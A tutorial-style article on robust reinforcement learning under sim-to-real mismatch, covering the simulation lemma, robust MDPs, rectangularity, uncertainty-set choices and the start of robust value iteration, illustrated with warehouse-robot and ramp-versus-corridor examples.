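# Robust reinforcement learning when training and deployment environments differ, and the limits of sim-to-real transfer with little data

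## Why a policy trained in one environment fails in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. This can take millions of attempts, so engineers usually train the program in a simulator, where attempts cost almost nothing and a crash breaks nothing. They then move the trained program to a real robot, vehicle or power plant, where it often performs worse. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train programs that keep working when the environment differs from the one they were trained in.

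### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

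A warehouse robot carrying a box can be modeled as an MDP with two states, *holding* and *dropped*, and two actions at each step, driving *fast* or *slow*. While the robot holds the box, a fast step earns a reward of 1 and a slow step earns 0.9. Once it drops the box, every step earns 0. In the simulator the grip never fails, so the robot stays in *holding* with probability 1 at either speed.

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. "Always drive fast" is a policy, and so is "drive slowly at first, then fast". The return is the total reward from one run, and the value of a policy is its expected return from a given starting state. A run lasts a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. For tasks with no natural end, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common alternative, in which a reward t steps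 in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If no single reward exceeds 1, the value cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon and replaces H. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69.

The policy trains in the simulator, called the nominal environment, and is then used in the warehouse, the deployment environment. Over 100 steps in the simulator, the best policy is to drive fast throughout, for a return of 100. Suppose that in the real warehouse the grip fails on 1% of fast steps and never on slow ones, and that a dropped box stays dropped. Driving fast throughout then gives an average return of 63.4, compared with 90 for driving slowly throughout. The best policy in the warehouse is to drive slowly for 89 steps and fast for the last 11, when little reward remains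 to lose, for an average return of 90.6. Over only 10 steps, the risk of dropping the box hardly matters, and driving fast throughout is still the best policy, with an average return of 9.6.

Over 100 steps, the robot collects 36.6 less reward in the real warehouse than it did in the simulator, and 27.2 less than the best policy for the real warehouse would have collected. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines the sim-to-real gap as the first of these, the difference between the same policy's scores in the two places on the same measure. The second is the reward lost by training in the wrong environment. Someone judging a policy can usually measure the first but has to estimate the second, because nobody knows the best real policy.

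Training also tends to find the simulator's mistakes, because a learning algorithm searches for any behaviour that scores well, and some behaviours score well only because the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, warn that a policy can reach excellent simulated performance just by exploiting modelling errors and odd corner cases. The warehouse robot drives fast because the one error in its simulator makes speed appear to have no drawback.

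### How the two environments can differ

Dynamics are the way the world responds to an action, and most simulators are weak at modelling contact between objects. Real materials deform, stick and slip, while simulators use simplified contact models to stay fast. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes an earlier set-up for training robot arms that gave the gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100, although everyday materials seldom go far above 1. Any grasp that pressed on the object at all succeeded in simulation, including grasps that no physical gripper could hold. Lower friction removed those grasps but made learning harder, and in early experiments policies trained from scratch at low friction learned nothing. The team settled on a coefficient of 2. Designers may therefore keep such an inaccuracy on purpose because it makes the task learnable.

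Differences between simulated and real actuators, the motors and the electronics that drive them, can also make a policy fail. Most simulators model motors as delivering the requested torque instantly and exactly. Real motors lag, saturate and have dead zones, and a sagging battery lowers their maximum torque. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) fitted a motor model to recorded joint movements. They trained one walking policy with this model and another with the simulator's default motor model, then ran both on the real robot. Over ten runs, the policy trained with the fitted model walked 46% farther on average and strayed 75% less in rotation. These results come from only one type of actuator.

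Observations also differ between simulation and reality. A simulated depth camera often adds the same Gaussian noise to every pixel. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a real camera's readings become less reliable with distance and are missing in whole patches at the edges of objects. A policy that has learned to average away the simulated noise may fail on real noise.

Delays are easy to overlook because many simulators have none. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that their simulated physics advances only after the policy returns an action. A physical robot keeps moving while the policy computes, so the command is based on an outdated state by the time it arrives. *Homeward* (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm, and performance fell sharply when the policy received images and joint readings that were a quarter of a second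 old. The policy plans several movements at a time, and when it plans from a position the arm has already left, the arm repeats motion it has already carried out.

The scene can also look different. A robot that learned to find a mug under even, simulated light may encounter glare, clutter and a patterned tablecloth in deployment. Even if the mug's weight and friction match the simulation, the robot can still fail because it does not recognise the mug.

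From here on the main concern is dynamics, the hardest of these mismatches to engineer away. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robot arms, notes that careful modelling and calibration can often reduce errors in a robot's geometry and control interface, but that errors in friction, backlash, deformation and contact are harder to correct because simulation engines capture these effects only partly. Mathematical work on transfer also focuses on dynamics, commonly assuming two MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition kernels. This assumption can cover some other mismatches too. A delay becomes a difference in dynamics if the state includes the commands still in transit, and a sluggish motor does so if the state includes what the motor is currently doing. A misleading camera image is harder to treat this way.

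### How much a small error can cost

Total variation (TV) distance measures how far apart two kernels are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. In the warehouse, when the robot takes a fast step with the box in hand, the probability of dropping it is 0 in the simulator and 0.01 in reality, so the TV distance is 0.01. For a slow step, the distance is 0.

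The basic result on transfer is the simulation lemma. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trace it to work by Michael Kearns and others from 1999 onward and state it in the form most useful here. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that, at every state and action, the two kernels differ by at most e in TV distance. Then the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the best real policy, in the real environment, by at most

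2H²e.

To prove this, we run one fixed policy in both environments. At each step, the two kernels send at most a fraction e of the probability to different next states. That fraction can lose at most all the remaining reward, which is no more than H, so each step adds at most H × e to the difference in return. The rest of the probability goes to the same states in both environments, and the same reasoning applies to it at the next step. Over H steps, the difference is at most H × H × e, where one factor of H is the number of steps and the other bounds the reward that can be lost at each step.

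The H²e bound covers one policy evaluated in both environments. Moving the policy that is best in reality into the simulator therefore changes its value by at most H²e. The simulator's own best policy does at least as well there, and moving it to reality changes its value by at most another H²e. In reality, it is therefore at most 2H²e worse than the best policy.

With H = 10 and e = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10, which is a useful guarantee. With H = 100 and the same e, the bound rises to 200, but no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the standard discounted bound on the change in a single policy's value is also nearly useless, at 99 out of a possible 100.

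Part of this is loose bookkeeping. Late in a run there is less than H left to lose, and counting only the reward still to come cuts the bound to H(H−1)e. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found a further source of slack. The standard argument lets a fresh fraction e go astray at every step, and over a long run these fractions can add up to more than the whole probability. Lobel and Parr instead follow the probability that the two environments still share, which after t steps is at least (1−e)^t. For one policy with known rewards, this limits the difference in value to

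H − (1 − (1−e)^H)/e,

and they prove that no smaller bound holds in general. Doubling it, as before, bounds the loss of the simulator's best policy.

| | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma, 2H²e | 2 | 200 |
| Counting only reward still to come, H(H−1)e | 0.90 | 99 |
| Lobel and Parr's bound, doubled | 0.88 | 73 |
| Actual loss of the warehouse robot | 0 | 27 |

*Upper bounds on the loss, and the loss in the warehouse example, all for e = 0.01.*

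Sharper analysis improves the guarantee, but at 100 steps it still allows a loss of up to 73 out of 100, which is too weak to be of much use. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from training simulators with a better objective, because even sharper analysis of the same gap would improve the guarantee little.

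The lemma as stated uses the worst mismatch over all states and actions. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version that averages the mismatch over the states a policy visits in the real environment. Under that version, a simulator's errors about icy floors don't matter for a robot that never leaves a dry building. But comparing two policies requires the simulator to be accurate in the states that each one visits, including those visited by the best policy for the real environment, which are unknown.

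### Why practice is often kinder than the bound

Lobel and Parr prove their bound tight with a two-state example. One state gives a reward and the other does not, and each step carries a small chance of moving permanently from the first to the second. The worst case is an irreversible transition, like the one the warehouse robot risks when it drives fast.

Many slips can be undone, because a policy observes the result of each action before choosing the next and can respond to unexpected errors. Suppose the warehouse robot has a third action, *pick up*, which returns a dropped box to the gripper in one step. The kernels still differ by 0.01 and the lemma still gives a bound of 200, yet driving fast and picking up whatever falls now collects about 99 out of 100, because each slip loses one step instead of the rest of the run. But feedback corrects only errors that the policy has learned to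 handle. The simulated grip never fails, so a policy that practises only from *holding* never encounters a dropped box and has no chance to learn to pick one up.

Experiments on hardware support the milder picture, at least for well-designed systems. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) ran a policy trained in simulation on a real robot arm without further tuning, under communication delays of 90 to 290 milliseconds. The average tracking error rose from 3.7 to 4.5 centimetres. The design helped limit the increase, because the learned policy only adds a small correction to a conventional controller. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports a humanoid robot performing a 43-second dance routine with a controller trained in simulation. Even at ten decisions a second, that is 430 steps, far beyond the point where the lemma is informative for e = 0.01. The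 training for hardware relied heavily on varying the simulator.

Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact match between simulator and reality is neither achievable nor necessary. That seems right, but it should not reassure anyone whose system can fail permanently. A robot that falls down a staircase is close to the lemma's worst case. The bound is best read as a warning about long tasks with irreversible mistakes, since it predicts performance poorly on other tasks.

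### Three ways to get data

So far we have assumed that both kernels are known. Usually at least one is unknown, and the learner must infer it from samples, each recording a state, an action and the next state. The difficulty depends on who chooses the states and actions, and Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases.

Some simulators, which theorists also call generative models, let the learner choose any state and action and then return a random next state. The learner can try the same situation a thousand times without having to work out how to reach it. Many physics simulators allow this. In MuJoCo, a widely used one, a robot's state is its joint positions and velocities, and Hemo and colleagues routinely reset these to chosen values in their method.

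In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets a fixed record of what some earlier policy did and cannot collect more data. The characteristic difficulty is coverage. For example, if the earlier policy never drove fast, the data contain no information about driving fast.

In live interaction, also called online learning, the learner acts and observes the results, and it can reach a state only through its own actions. It has to divide its time between actions that look good and actions it knows little about, and on real equipment its mistakes can cause damage.

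The word "simulator" has two meanings in this field. In theoretical papers, as Wagenmaker and colleagues note, it often means an environment that the learner can reset to any state on demand, without implying that the environment is inaccurate. Roboticists use it to mean an approximate model of a real machine. A theorem about learning "with a simulator" may therefore be irrelevant to the sim-to-real gap.

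### Two kinds of scarcity

"Too little data" can mean two things, and the remedies are different.

One cause of failure is a shortage of samples from the training environment. The learner then has only a rough estimate of the nominal kernel, and its policy performs poorly even in the training environment. This happens when a simulator is slow to run, or when the nominal environment is a set of past records, such as a hospital's treatment data. More samples of the same kind fix this problem. The sample complexity is the number of samples needed to find a policy within a stated error of the best one.

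The other is a shortage of samples from the deployment environment. The learner may know its simulator perfectly and still not know how reality differs from it, and more simulation doesn't help. The warehouse robot could drive a billion simulated steps and only become more certain that boxes never fall. In the real warehouse, it needs 299 fast steps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip, and many more to tell a slip rate of 1% from one of 2%. Likewise, more of the hospital's old records would give a more accurate description of past patients without showing how next year's will differ.

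In robotics, the serious shortage is usually of data from the target environment. *LocoMuJoCo* describes training runs of 153 million simulated steps that take about 50 minutes on one graphics card. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) tests methods on about 5,000 transitions from the target environment, roughly one for every 30,000 of those simulated steps. That amount is meant to reflect settings such as nuclear plant control, where collecting more is often impractical. Neither source is enough alone, because the plentiful data come from the wrong dynamics and the data with the right dynamics may cover too little of the task to learn from (*RIFT*, 2026).

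Real data can also be missing where they would help most. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a simulator with recordings from a Digit humanoid robot. The policy trained in simulation could not walk backwards on the real robot without falling, so the recordings contained no valid backward walking. Without that data, the method could not find the correction that would have reproduced the fall in simulation.

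Much of the theory of robust reinforcement learning addresses the first shortage by working out how many samples from the nominal environment are enough to find a policy that performs well across a specified set of other environments. These results do not establish whether the real environment belongs to that set. Engineers can determine that only from knowledge of the deployment environment, which may come from measurements, physics or trials.

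An engineer with an imperfect simulator has four broad options. The simplest is to deploy the policy that performs best in the simulator unchanged. This works when the mismatch is small relative to the length of the task, but provably fails in some cases when the mismatch is larger. The second is to define a set of environments, any of which could be the real one, and train the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. The third is to vary the simulator at random during training so that the policy performs well on average across many versions of it. The fourth is to collect some data from the real environment and use it to correct the simulator, the policy or both.

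## Choosing the set of environments to guard against

The robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, is the mathematical form of training for the worst case over a set of environments. It keeps the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP but replaces the single transition kernel with an uncertainty set U, a collection of kernels any of which might be the real one. The robust value of a policy π is the lowest expected return it gets over all kernels P in the set. The aim is to find the policy with the highest robust value:

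max over π of min over P in U of V(π, P).

Researchers often describe the minimum as a choice made by an imaginary opponent, called nature or the adversary, who picks the kernel after seeing the policy.

If the real kernel lies in the set, the policy's expected return in reality is at least its robust value. Otherwise, the calculation guarantees nothing. But a very large set is no use either. If the warehouse robot's set included a kernel in which every step drops the box, no policy would have a robust value above 1, and the robot would have no reason to drive slowly.

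*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu et al., 2025) traces the robust MDP to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Most of the work on it came after 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to solve robust MDPs efficiently if the set of environments has a property now called rectangularity. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the result to a broader kind of rectangular set in 2013.

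### Rectangularity

A set of environments is state-action rectangular if the next-state distribution for each state and action can be chosen independently from its own set. Choosing the worst distribution for driving fast in one aisle then doesn't restrict the distribution for driving slowly there, or for any action in another aisle. A set is state-rectangular if choices for different states are independent, but choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

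An example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how much the choice of set matters. We can picture it as a robot that repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and from either room the robot returns to the doors. The engineer doesn't know which door is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always chose correctly would collect a total discounted reward of 4.74.

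A state-action rectangular set treats the doors separately. Each might lead to the empty room, so the set includes a kernel in which both do, and every policy has a robust value of 0. A state-rectangular set can require the two doors' chances of leading to the reward to add up to 1. Choosing a door by coin toss at each visit then has a robust value of 2.37, while always taking the same door still has a robust value of 0. The best policy for a state-rectangular set may therefore have to be random, whereas a state-action rectangular set always has a deterministic best policy.

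Now suppose the set contains only two kernels, one for each arrangement of the doors. The robot can try a door once, remember the result and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 4.29. But the usual results for state-rectangular sets require the set to be convex, so it must also contain every mixture of its members. In one mixture, each door leads to the reward half the time. Remembering the result doesn't help there, and the best guarantee falls back to 2.37. The assumptions that make the problem tractable can therefore remove the benefit of learning which environment the robot is in.

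### Why general sets are hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, a result that *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits to Wiesemann and his co-authors. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), approximating the answer is also NP-hard.

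Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and others. In it, a traveller moves at random between n towns along one-way roads and earns a reward of 1 for each visit to the home town. The traveller makes no decisions, so there is only one policy to evaluate. As in any kernel, the probabilities on the roads out of each town sum to 1. The uncertainty set also requires the probabilities on the roads into each town to sum to 1.

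Under the worst kernel, the traveller stays away from home for as long as possible. The second requirement limits the average time between visits home to n steps, so the discounted return is at least 1/(1−γⁿ). The return reaches this minimum only if some route visits every town exactly once before coming home. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether a map has such a route, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

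The second requirement causes the difficulty because it makes the road out of one town depend on the roads out of all the others. A rectangular set has no such requirement, so we can find the worst case one state at a time, using the method described in the next section. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that rectangular sets are the only ones for which this state-by-state method works whatever the rewards. Other sets need other methods, and some may be easier to solve than the hardness proofs suggest. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that one such proof relies on a set with many linear constraints, while the sets this paper studies have a single error budget shared by all states.

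### What rectangularity costs

Real uncertainty is seldom rectangular, because one unknown quantity often affects many states. The same friction coefficient applies wherever the robot touches the floor, and the same battery voltage affects every motor. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that statistical estimates also link states, for example when an engineer fits all the transition probabilities together and gets a joint confidence region.

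Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp and then slide a crate across a floor of the same material, and receives a reward of 10 if both succeed. With high friction, the climb succeeds with probability 0.95 and the slide with probability 0.80. With low friction, these probabilities are swapped. Either way, the robot completes the task with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so its expected return is 7.6. A rectangular set allows low friction on the ramp and high friction on the floor in the same run, which lowers the probability to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and the robust value to 6.4. If another job offered a certain return of 7, a robot planning against the rectangular set would choose that job, although the crate task has a higher expected return at either friction level.

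The penalty grows with the number of states at which the set combines incompatible conditions, but the policy gains some protection against conditions that change during a run. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, for convex rectangular sets, the best guaranteed return stays the same even if the kernel can change from step to step. A policy trained for a rectangular set of friction values therefore also guards against changes in friction as ice melts. An engineer who expects such changes loses less by assuming rectangularity than one who is sure that friction will stay constant.

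### Factor models and limited deviations

Researchers have looked for sets that link states and still allow efficient calculation. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proposes a factor model, in which each next-state distribution is a mixture of a few shared distributions:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′).

The weights uᵢ are known, and each factor wᵢ can vary within its own set. In a medical model, the factors might be typical courses of a disease, with weights that depend on the patient's condition and treatment. An error in one course then affects every patient to whom it applies. Factor models suit robots less well because each factor is a single distribution over next states, shared by all the states that use it, whereas a robot's next position depends on its current one.

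Linking states through shared factors gains little. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that if rewards depend only on the current state and action, every policy has the same robust value over a factor set as over the smallest state-action rectangular set that contains it. The worst version of each factor is the one with the lowest expected future value, and it is the same for every state, so linking the states doesn't exclude the worst case. If rewards also depend on the next state, the worst version can differ between states, but Grand-Clément shows that evaluating a policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor.

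Factor models remain useful for problems with very many states. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) places an uncertainty set around each of d factors, whereas an ordinary model would need one for every state-action pair. This structure, called d-rectangularity, makes the problem smaller but not much less pessimistic.

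Another approach limits how often the kernel can depart from the nominal one. The "lightning does not strike twice" model allows at most K departures in a run. To solve it, we add the number of departures so far to the state, which makes the problem rectangular again. Mannor and others generalised this in 2016 to k-rectangular sets, in which past transitions can leave at most k different sets of possibilities for the remaining states. A limit of K departures gives k = K + 1.

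These sets exclude the case where the transition probabilities take their worst values at every step, which ordinary rectangular sets allow. Grand-Clément points out, however, that the policy has to know which transition probabilities applied at each past step. A robot sees only what happened. If the simulator assumes that the grip never fails, a dropped box would show that the real probabilities differ. But if the slip rate rose to 1% for a single step, the box would usually stay in the gripper and the robot would notice nothing. The general method also assumes a finite horizon in which no state occurs twice, and some sets are k-rectangular only for a very large k.

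### Sets that change the odds: KL and chi-squared

Most published work therefore assumes rectangularity. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers often hand-pick a small ball around the nominal kernel. At each state and action, the ball contains every next-state distribution within a chosen radius of the simulator's. Which distributions fall inside depends heavily on how we measure distance.

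A robot can reach its goal by an icy ramp or through a corridor. In the simulator, the ramp succeeds with probability 0.95, and the reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure. The corridor always succeeds and gives a reward of 8, so the ramp has the higher expected reward, at 9.5.

Let P⁰ be the simulator's distribution over outcomes and P an alternative. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences of P from P⁰ are

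KL = Σ P(s′) ln( P(s′) / P⁰(s′) )

χ² = Σ ( P(s′) − P⁰(s′) )² / P⁰(s′).

The KL and chi-squared divergences of P from the simulator's distribution P⁰ are infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P⁰. A KL or chi-squared set can therefore change the odds of outcomes the simulator already produces, but it can't add new outcomes.

With a KL radius of 0.14, the ramp's success rate can fall to 0.80, because 0.80 ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.14. The ramp is then worth 8. The corridor has only one outcome in the simulator, so it is worth 8 at any radius. The two routes are equally good at 0.14, and the corridor is better at any larger radius.

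A chi-squared radius of 0.47 gives the same result. As long as the radius is not too large, the worst case for a chi-squared set is the average payoff minus √(radius × variance of the payoff). The ramp's payoff has a variance of 4.75, so its worst case is 9.5 − √(0.47 × 4.75) ≈ 8. The corridor's payoff has no variance, so its worst case equals its average. These sets therefore lead to a more cautious policy only where outcomes in the simulator are uncertain.

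KL and chi-squared sets differ most in how they treat rare events. Suppose we choose each radius so that an outcome's probability can rise from 0.5 to at most 0.6. The probability of a rare failure can then rise from 0.001 to about 0.0125 in the KL set and about 0.0073 in the chi-squared set. KL is more suitable if the simulator includes the right failures but may badly underestimate how likely the rare ones are.

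In the warehouse robot's simulator, the grip never fails, so a KL or chi-squared set of any radius contains only the simulator's own kernel. The robust policy is therefore the same as the ordinary one, and the robot drives fast throughout.

### Sets that add outcomes: total variation and contamination

Total variation distance, which we met in the simulation lemma, has the formula

TV = ½ Σ | P(s′) − P⁰(s′) |.

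Total variation (TV) distance stays finite when P includes outcomes that the simulator rules out. A TV set of radius ρ allows up to ρ of the probability to move to any outcome. With a radius of 0.15, the ramp's success rate falls to 0.80 and the ramp is worth 8, as under the KL set. But 0.15 of the corridor's probability can also move to a failure that never occurs in the simulator, which lowers the corridor's value to 0.85 × 8 = 6.8. The ramp is now clearly better, and remains so at every TV radius below 0.75. Both sets lower the ramp's success rate by the same amount, so the decision changes only because the sets have different shapes.

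A total variation (TV) set can include outcomes that are physically impossible. The worst-case formula that He and colleagues use contains the lowest value of any state in the MDP, because the displaced probability can always go to that state. In effect, a robot on a flat floor could be at the bottom of a staircase one step later. Over 100 steps, a radius of 0.01 allows a 63% chance of at least one such disaster, so a radius that is reasonable for a single decision may be far too large for a long task.

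A contamination set is a simpler relative. It contains the kernels

P = (1 − R) P⁰ + R q,

where R is a fixed fraction and q is any distribution at all. In words, the simulator is right most of the time, and with probability R something arbitrary happens. With R = 0.16 the ramp is worth 8.0 and the corridor 6.7.

Contamination sets are easy to compute with, but if R is the same everywhere, they have a serious weakness, which is that they give no information about which actions are risky. The worst q always leads to the same worst state, whatever the robot does. This changes every action's value by the same amount, so it cannot affect the choice between them. The only other effect is to multiply the discount factor by 1 − R, so the robust policy is the one that is optimal in the simulator with this smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.01, the effective horizon shrinks from 100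 steps to about 50, which may make the robot less willing to pursue distant rewards.

Some researchers penalize the adversary for distance from the nominal kernel instead of fixing a radius. In the version He and colleagues describe, the adversary may use any kernel, but the return increases by β times that kernel's divergence from the nominal one, so large departures seldom help the adversary. The choice of divergence matters as much here as it does with a fixed radius. With KL, the penalty is infinite for any kernel that allows an outcome the simulator rules out.

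### Sets that allow small displacements: Wasserstein

Many physics simulators are deterministic, and their errors are small shifts in where things end up. If the simulator puts the gripper at 10.0 cm and the real gripper stops at 10.1 cm, the KL and chi-squared divergences between the simulated and real outcome distributions are infinite, and the TV distance is 1, its maximum. All three values would be the same if the error were a metre instead of a millimetre.

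Wasserstein distance does. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other:

W = min over κ of Σ κ(x, y) d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is the distance between outcomes x and y, and κ(x, y) is the amount of probability that moves from x to y. For the gripper it is 0.1 cm. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this fits what engineers usually believe about a model: it may be slightly wrong all the time or very wrong on rare occasions, but not very wrong often. A radius of 1 cm allows an error of 1 cm at every step, or an error of 1 m with probability 0.01. Abdullah and colleagues use a version based on squared distances, which is stricter about large errors. With the same radius, an error that occurs with probability 0.01 can be only 10 cm.

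To use Wasserstein distance, the engineer has to define the distance between any two states. This is easy for positions, but a robot's state also includes angles and speeds, so the engineer must decide how large an error in speed counts the same as a one-centimetre error in position. A poor choice can understate important errors. For example, a gripper one millimetre too far to the left may miss the handle, even though its position is very close to one that would succeed.

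For the ramp and the corridor, the result depends on how far a failure leaves the robot from where it should be. Suppose that distance is 1 m for the ramp and 10 m for the corridor. A radius of 0.15 m then allows a 15-point drop in the ramp's success rate but only a 1.5-point drop in the corridor's. With these drops, the ramp is worth 8 and the corridor 7.9.

### Sets over physical parameters

An engineer can also describe the uncertainty in the simulator's own terms. If φ stands for quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength, the set is

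U = { P_φ : φ in Φ },

where Φ is a range of plausible values. Each member is a complete simulator with one set of parameters, so the same friction applies everywhere, and the worst case obeys the laws of physics as the simulator models them.

Abdullah and colleagues first tried a more flexible approach, representing the uncertain dynamics with neural networks, but the worst cases they found made no physical sense. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the pole's angle changed while its angular velocity did not. They then varied the simulator's specifications instead, such as the length of a pole or the mass of a robot's torso, and used Wasserstein distance to limit the changes. They limited the average distance over the states and actions that a random policy visits, because a separate limit for each of infinitely many states would be unmanageable.

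Parameter sets are usually not rectangular, so the hardness results apply to them in general. But they are narrower and less pessimistic, and *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives this as a reason to use them anyway. The paper relates the difficulty of finding the worst case to how far the set is from the nearest rectangular one. With only two or three parameters, an engineer can try a grid of values.

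The main limitation is that a parameter set contains only what the simulator can represent. If the simulator doesn't model backlash in the gears, no value of φ will produce it. If the ramp's success rate falls to 0.80 at the lowest plausible friction and friction doesn't affect the corridor, the ramp and the corridor are both worth 8, as under KL. These values don't account for an unexpected obstacle in the corridor, which lies outside the set.

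| Set | Size at which the ramp is worth 8 | Corridor at that size | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.14 | 8 | equal; corridor at any larger radius |
| Chi-squared | 0.47 | 8 | equal; corridor at any larger radius |
| TV | 0.15 | 6.8 | ramp |
| Contamination | 0.16 | 6.7 | ramp |
| Wasserstein | 0.15 m | 7.9 | ramp; corridor above about 0.16 m |
| Friction range | lowest friction gives 0.80 success | 8 | equal; corridor if friction can be lower |

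*The worst-case value of the corridor when each set is just large enough to lower the ramp's value from 9.5 to 8.*

### Matching the set to the mismatch

The engineer should first check whether the real system can fail in a way the simulator cannot. If it can, KL and chi-squared sets are unsafe as they stand. One remedy is to add the failure to the simulator with a small probability. Giving the corridor a 1% chance of failure lowers its worst-case value under a KL radius of 0.14 from 8 to 7.2, which makes the ramp the better route. Because the choice of route can depend on the assumed probability, the engineer should try several values. The other remedy is to use a set that allows new outcomes, such as a TV set restricted to physically possible next states.

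The size of the set should also vary with the engineer's confidence in each part of the simulator, since engineers usually know that some parts are less reliable than others. In the warehouse, the real kernel differs from the simulator by 0.01 in TV distance, and only when the robot drives fast. A TV set with a radius of 0.01 for every action contains the real kernel, but it also contains kernels in which the box falls just as easily at low speed. Driving slowly then seems to offer no protection, so the robust policy drives fast throughout and collects 63.4 in the real warehouse. With a radius of 0.01 for fast steps and 0 for slow ones, the robust policy is the best policy for the real warehouse and collects 90.6 there.

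If the uncertainty is about a few measurable quantities, such as friction or payload, a parameter set is the natural choice. It keeps the links between states and gives worst cases that an engineer can recognise. Wasserstein sets suit small errors spread over many movements, such as those from flexing joints or imprecise contact. KL and chi-squared sets suit a simulator built from records that include all the important outcomes but may have their frequencies wrong, such as a hospital's treatment data when next year's patients may be sicker. The shape of the set also affects how many samples are needed to train the policy, which a later section covers.

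These choices can be combined. For a delivery robot, the set might include a range of floor friction values and, only on stairs, a small total-variation allowance for falls that the simulator does not model. After training, the engineer should check whether the worst kernel the calculation found could really occur. If the pole turns with no angular velocity, or the floor is icy under one wheel and rough under the next, the policy loses reward by guarding against an impossible environment, and the set should be narrower.

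## Computing the policy with the best worst case

When the uncertainty set is rectangular, we can find the best robust policy much as we would solve an ordinary MDP. We compute the return still achievable from each state, then choose the action with the highest expected return. But at every step, we also have to find the worst next-state distribution in the set.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the highest return that any policy can guarantee from state s, and Q(s, a) the highest return it can guarantee after taking action a there. In an ordinary MDP, Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, a relation known as the Bellman equation. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, credit the robust version to Iyengar. It replaces the expected value with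 the lowest expected value over the set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′), where V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Here U(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions for that state and action.

The equation has a separate minimum for each state and action, so it matters whether the set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst distribution for every state and action at once, and the resulting kernel is still in the set. For a set that is not rectangular, such as the one in the crate task, the equation gives the robust value of a larger set than the engineer intended.

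To solve the equation, we put a guess for V into the right-hand side and use the result as the next guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most c at every state. Their expected values under any one distribution then differ by at most c, and so do their lowest expected values over the set. Multiplying by γ shrinks the difference to at most γc, and taking the best action in each state cannot increase it. The update is therefore a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution and repeating the update brings any guess towards it. With γ = 0.99, about 460 repetitions shrink the initial error a hundredfold.

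### Robust value iteration

The resulting algorithm is robust value iteration:

1. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in U(s, a) with the lowest expected V.
3. Set Q(s, a) to the reward plus γ times that lowest expected value.
4. Set V(s) to the largest Q(s, a) in each state.
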